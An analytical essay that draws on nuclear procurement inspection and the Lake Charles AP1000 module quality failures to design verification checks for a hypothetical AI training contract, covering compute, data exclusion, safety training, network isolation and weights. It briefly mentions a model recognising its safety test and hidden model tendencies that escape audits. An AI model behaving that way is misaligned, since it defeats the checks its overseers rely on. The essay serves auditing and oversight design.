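Nuclear plants also use ordinary commercial parts, whose makers never followed Appendix B. Before such a part can be used for a safety function, it must go through "commercial-grade dedication". An engineer works out what the part must do in an accident, lists the characteristics that matter, sets an acceptable result for each, and chooses from four methods of checking them.

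| Method | What the buyer does | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and inspections | Examines the part, usually after delivery | Some tests destroy the part |
| Supplier survey | Visits the supplier to see whether its own controls cover the characteristic | The controls may lapse after the visit |
| Source verification | Watches workers make or test this part | Covers only the steps the inspector watches |
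| Performance record | Relies on how the same part has performed before | The maker may have changed the part since |

EFCOG's *Procurement Engineering Task Team FAQ*, written by a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, works through several components. One is a relay, an electrically operated switch that must start an emergency generator within 60 seconds of a power cut. If the relay fails, radioactive material could reach the public.

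The buyer orders two relays, one to install and one to test. An inspector at the factory watches workers make both to confirm that the materials and methods match the specification. After delivery, the buyer checks that the test relay works, then stresses it until it breaks, to find its limits. Further checks confirm that the installed relay would survive an earthquake.

Neither method would be enough by itself. The buyer can't break the relay it needs, and breaking the other one is informative only if the two are alike. The inspector went to the factory to confirm that they were. The old relay had worked for 40 years without a fault. EFCOG takes this as a sign that failure is unlikely, but doesn't use it to accept the new relay. That seems right, because the maker may have changed the contacts or the plastic at any time in those 40 years. Since 1989, the NRC has advised against relying on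 a performance record alone, except under strict conditions.

The same part may need different checks depending on where it is used. For a stainless-steel pipe that cools spent fuel, EFCOG suggests a full chemical and physical analysis of sample pieces. If an identical pipe carries radioactive liquid, and a leak would do only minor harm to one worker, a quick X-ray scan for chromium and nickel might be enough. EFCOG quotes industry guidance that the final decision is "inherently subjective", so two competent engineers could choose different checks for the same part.

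### When a factory measurement can stand for the installed part

A measurement made in a factory may be out of date by the time the part is in the reactor. Licences for new American reactors include a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with a result that the plant must achieve before the operator may load fuel. The list is called ITAAC, for "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria". Many of its entries concern "as-built" properties, normally meaning the physical properties a component has after it is installed in its final location.

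The definition for the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor, makes an exception when the operator can technically justify relying on an earlier measurement and later fabrication, handling, installation and testing do not alter the property.

The thickness of a steel plate is fairly easy to verify, because transport doesn't make steel thinner. The operator still has to show that this is the plate someone measured, usually from a number marked on it, and that nobody ground it down afterwards. The distance between two tall steel walls is harder to verify, since a crane may bend them and welding may pull them out of line. Measuring that distance again once the walls are in place is simpler than proving that nothing moved them.

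The NRC's *ITAAC Attributes for As-Built Inspection* (2007) tells inspectors to examine at least three critical attributes of each ITAAC entry they select. They should take their own measurements in the plant where appropriate, and use the operator's records where a field inspection isn't applicable or isn't enough. The NRC's *Inspection of the ITAAC-Related Design and Fabrication Requirements* (2013) adds checks on a component's markings and on whether it was stored in suitable conditions.

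### The modules from Lake Charles

The AP1000 reactor was a severe test of these rules because builders assemble much of it from large modules made elsewhere. A plant in Lake Charles, Louisiana, made structural modules for four AP1000s, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The plant was called Shaw Modular Solutions until the engineering company CB&I bought its parent in 2013.

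There were early signs of trouble with purchasing. Shaw Nuclear Services, the sister company that ordered the modules, appears twice (April 2010 and September 2011) in *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)*, the NRC's list of reports with findings under Criterion VII. The Lake Charles plant has a January 2012 entry in the NRC's companion list for special processes such as welding.

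In September 2012 the NRC (2012) sent five inspectors to the plant unannounced. They found that the plant had not properly controlled how welding wire was issued, and that the problem had come back after the plant had declared it solved. The plant had also written rules for late entries in its quality records, closed the complaint that had prompted them, and then deleted the rules from the next version of the procedure. The inspectors noted other faults they considered minor, such as unqualified welding procedures and sign-off sheets that listed the same weld twice. They still concluded that the manufacturing met the requirements overall.

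In November and December 2013, the companies licensed to build the reactors reported a significant breakdown in the plant's quality programme. An evaluation had found that the plant was applying seven of the eighteen criteria ineffectively, including those for special processes, inspection, purchased material and records, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Chicago Bridge & Iron Lake Charles* (2015). Quality may have worsened after the 2012 visit, or five days of sampling may have given too favourable an impression. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the NRC had been finding problems with the plant's corrective actions since January 2011.

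Missing paperwork also caused trouble. In 2012 Vogtle's independent construction monitor reported missing documents and signatures, which E&E News' *Southern's path to 'first' new reactor filled with pitfalls* describes as a big reason for delays. In 2013 Shaw Modular Solutions told the NRC that it had not yet determined whether certain splices, which join steel reinforcing bars, were qualified. The splices were already in modules it had supplied to both projects. A buyer can't easily check such a splice on arrival if other steel covers it, and checking is even harder once the concrete is poured.

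Some of the records were unreliable because people had cheated. *Nuke Project Workers Conspired to Cheat Welder Tests*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, reports that workers at the plant conspired to cheat on a welder qualification test. An inspector who later checked that every welder had a valid qualification would have found the paperwork in order. ENR also reports that the NRC settled a case in which an employee had been fired after raising concerns about faulty reinforcing bars. The firing may have discouraged many other employees from reporting problems.

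The plant stopped work on its own initiative on 13 January 2014 and lifted the last restrictions on 8 April. NRC inspectors who visited that February found that the plant had missed several chances to stop sooner and to assess the modules already made. On its fifth inspection, in December 2014, the NRC found most of the work in order. But the company had corrected only the welding problem and had not reviewed whether its whole quality programme now worked.

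Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, blames the reliance on certificates. Devanney writes that Westinghouse and the utilities saw no need to have anyone at Lake Charles, that there were "zero outside inspectors", and that the modules arrived so far out of specification that they didn't fit. The NRC visited five times, so the claim about inspectors is too strong. But the visits described in its reports lasted a week each, and a regulator who samples the work can't replace a buyer's inspector who can refuse to let a module leave.

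The owners abandoned V.C. Summer in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's second new reactor entered service in 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than $30 billion. Design changes and Westinghouse's bankruptcy contributed to these problems along with the module faults, so the totals are a poor guide to how much better inspection in Lake Charles would have saved.

Criterion VII already allowed every kind of check that might have helped, but the buyers relied on the wrong evidence for some properties. When inspectors did find faults, the plant was slow to fix the causes.

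### The NRC's 2026 procedures

Companies now want to build many reactors largely in factories, so this problem may become more common. In July 2026 the NRC issued *Engineering, Design, and Fabrication Requirements*, a procedure for inspecting advanced reactors. It suggests placing hold points at critical steps that nobody can verify after final assembly. It also warns of past problems, such as incomplete records of the actual fabrication, design changes outside the approved process, and poor oversight by the reactor's owner.

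Most of this is sensible but not new. The 2013 procedure contains almost the same advice on hold points and the same list of past problems.

The NRC's *Buildings and Structures* (2026), in force since April, gives an example of evidence that disappears. Builders place soil under and around a foundation in layers, typically 6 to 12 inches thick, and compact each one. In the NRC's experience, doing this badly causes the worst foundation faults. The ground under a finished foundation is hard to inspect, so inspectors should watch the work and the density tests as each layer goes down. Engineers can, however, check deep concrete piles after they are finished by sending sound waves through the concrete to look for defects.

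The same procedure covers cases where the operator plans to rely later on what its own quality inspector saw during installation. The NRC's inspectors should review a sample of those observations at the time. This is useful because the observations can't be repeated once the wall is closed.

An industry proposal could make such timing impossible for some parts. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Fabrication of ASME Code Items Prior to the Identification of an Owner/Licensee* (2025) proposes letting a reactor designer start making large components before any power company has ordered them. The NRC would gain authority over a component only once an owner accepted it, perhaps after the factory had finished. The institute concedes that the NRC might then be able to review the work only in retrospect, but doesn't expect this to weaken the NRC's assurance. That is plausible for a dimension, which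 anyone can measure again, but much less convincing for the temperature of a weld, unless someone independent of the factory recorded it at the time.

### One AI contract, line by line

Suppose the health service hasn't yet signed its contract. It wants five things from the ninety-day run on 10,000 chips:

- The whole job must use no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- No patient records may go into the training.
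- The developer must train the model on 50,000 medical conversations that teach it to refuse dangerous requests.
- The training machines must have no connection to the internet.
- The developer must deliver the weights that this run produced.

The earlier table of surviving evidence shows which of these requirements the service could still check after the run. The next table lists a check for each requirement and when to do it.

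| Requirement | Check | Timing | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | Auditor compares the operator's chip-hour meters with the developer's logs, after counting the chips and sealing the spare ones | Count and seals before the start, meters throughout | Work in another hall, or a false utilisation figure |
| No patient records | Service plants invented patients in its database, and auditor searches the hashed input files and tests the weights for the planted numbers | Planting before anyone copies the database, search during the run, test on delivery | Reworded records, or a few files missing from the list |
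| Safety training | Auditor receives hashes of the conversations and the checkpoint, replays part of the training, and tests the result | Hold point before this stage, test on delivery | The model may recognise the test |
| Network isolation | Auditor tries to reach the internet from the training machines, including through approved software stores | Before the start, then repeatedly | A brief connection between tests, or a disk that someone carries in |
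| Right weights | Developer signs a hash of the final checkpoint, and service compares it with the delivered file | When the run ends, and on delivery | Whether the declared run really produced that checkpoint |

The service should consider which unit to use for the ceiling. The developer's logs account for 18 million chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, which is within the limit. If the missing 3.6 million chip-hours went into the same job, the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the limit. With a ceiling in FLOP, the two sides could argue for months about whether utilisation was 40 per cent or 38 per cent.

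The contract could avoid much of that argument by setting a ceiling of 20 million H100 chip-hours, which a meter can count directly. But a developer that reached 50 per cent utilisation could do 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP without breaking the contract. The service would have to decide whether easier checking is worth the looser limit.

The requirement for safety training also needs careful wording, since it could mean that the developer carried out the training or that the model became safe. Replay can support the claim that the training took place, but it can't show that the model is safe. Tests of the delivered model bear on its safety, but a model might pass them without having been trained on the 50,000 conversations. If the service wants both the training and a safe model, the contract should list them separately.

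An auditor can easily test whether a network is isolated at any one moment, but establishing that it stayed isolated for ninety days is hard. If a fault opens the network for three days, one test on a random day of each week has only about a 40 per cent chance of catching it. An automatic attempt to connect to the outside every hour would be far better and cost almost nothing. The auditor should control the device that makes the attempts, because a program on the developer's machines could falsely report that they had failed.

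The as-built rule is useful for the final delivery. A safety test on a checkpoint is like a factory measurement, and it can count as evidence about the delivered model if the two files have the same hash. If the developer then compresses the weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers so that the model runs on cheaper machines, the hashes no longer match. Compression doesn't add patient records to the training data, so the evidence that they were excluded can still be used if the developer shows how it made the new file. But compression can change the model's answers, so the service should repeat the safety tests.

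In practice the health service may buy a model whose training ended months ago, which would put it in the same position as the reactor owner in the Nuclear Energy Institute's proposal. It could still compare hashes, test the weights and read whatever logs the developer kept, but it would be too late to plant invented patients or find out whether the network was closed in the second week. A developer that expects such customers could pay an auditor to do the common checks during training. The developer would have to guess which checks future buyers will want, and it is unlikely to include one for a promise about a single hospital's records.

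### Two checks that read the same log

Several rows of the table combine checks, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The benefit depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. For two checks,

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two checks each miss 20 per cent of violations. Out of 100 violations, the first check misses 20. If the second uses unrelated evidence and fails independently, it misses 20 per cent of those 20, so 4 of the 100 go undetected.

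If both checks rely on the developer's log, and each misses exactly the violations that the developer left out of it, the second check catches none of the 20 that the first missed. The health service has then paid for a second check that adds no protection, and 20 per cent of violations still escape. A third check on the same log would add nothing, whereas three independent checks would reduce the share that escapes to 0.8 per cent. Real pairs of checks will usually fall between complete overlap and full independence. For example, if the second check misses half of what the first missed, 10 per cent of violations escape.

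A similar overlap existed at Lake Charles. In December 2014 the NRC examined a certificate of conformance for one module and found that staff had based it on weld logs, material certificates and "travelers", the sheets that follow a part through the shop. This was the correct procedure, but a false entry in a weld log would pass into the certificate, so a buyer who reviewed both would not have two independent checks. In the later stages of fabrication, the plant's engineers also compared modules with the current drawings. This could reveal a missing part regardless of what was in the logs, but staff did not base the certificate on that comparison.

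For structural bolts in a new nuclear facility, EFCOG accepts a survey of the supplier's controls, partly because dozens of bolts would have to fail before the structure gave way. But those failures may not be independent. If all the bolts come from one badly made batch, they may well fail together. Testing a sample on delivery would add little cost and wouldn't rely on the supplier's laboratory.

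The operator's meters and the developer's log are a better pair of checks on the compute ceiling than two reports from the developer's software, at least if the operator isn't a large investor in the developer. For any two checks, the auditor can ask whether one false file or one dishonest employee could defeat both.

Adding checks also adds false alarms. If the contract uses ten independent checks and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest runs, an honest developer has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm on each run. The contract should therefore specify what happens after an alarm, such as a second measurement, before anyone stops the job.

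### Cost, delay and who is responsible

The regulator's share of the cost of these checks may be smaller than it sounds. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Implementation During Construction and Pre-Construction Activities* (2022) estimates that direct inspection of a new plant's quality programme takes about 866 hours in the first year, or about 22 working weeks for one person. Under the procedure, inspectors should focus on watching work as it happens, although they also read completed records. The 2013 procedure on design and fabrication estimates another 640 hours over the whole construction period. Suppliers and buyers bear the larger expense because they have to write procedures, keep records and pay their own inspectors.

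Heavy requirements may also drive suppliers away. The number of American firms with the main certificates for making nuclear components fell from about 500 in 1980 to roughly 125 in 2009, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Vendor Inspection Program* (2010). American utilities ordered almost no new reactors in those years, so the decline may have had little to do with the burden of inspection.

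The evidence on delay is more direct. Hartz, who had been involved in the work on the modules, gave ENR the example of a welder making a 14-inch weld where the drawing asked for 12 inches. The extra length did no harm, but the report had to go from Lake Charles to Pittsburgh, then to Charlotte and back, before anyone could remove the red tag from the part. Each such change took "months and months", he said. He thought having Westinghouse and NRC staff at or near the plant would have sped things up. So more inspection at the source might have reduced the delay, provided the people there had authority to accept small deviations.

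An AI contract could settle many of these cases in advance. For example, the developer shouldn't need permission to restart a crashed run from the last checkpoint, as long as it records the restart. But if the developer adds a new dataset, the run should probably wait until the auditor has the dataset's hash.

A more basic objection is that this method covers only the properties somebody thought to list. Nobody had listed oversulfated chondroitin sulfate as a contaminant to look for in heparin. A health service could check all five of its requirements and still receive a model with a hidden tendency that none of them covers. It could keep part of its budget for open-ended inspection, in which skilled people look for anything odd, but it is hard to set a pass mark for that in a contract.

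Dividing the checks among many firms can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. The NRC Office of the Inspector General describes a chain in which the reactor's owner oversees its main contractor, the contractor oversees its suppliers, and each supplier oversees its own suppliers. In 2010 the NRC office responsible for new reactors didn't know how many suppliers there were. Some suppliers didn't know all their duties, and many were confused about how to accept commercial parts.

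At Lake Charles, the chain slowed the reporting of a problem. The plant identified a faulty welding procedure in December 2013. In March 2014 it finished analyzing the causes and concluded that there had been a significant breakdown. Its parent's power division did not open its own report until July, and the NRC received formal notice on 10 September. The NRC asked both companies to explain the timing.

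The AI contract also depends on several firms. If the auditor's network test fails, the developer may blame the cloud company's settings and the cloud company may blame the developer's software. The contract should name one person responsible for each check and set a deadline for reporting a failure directly to the health service. It should also make the developer answerable for all five requirements, even when another firm holds the evidence.
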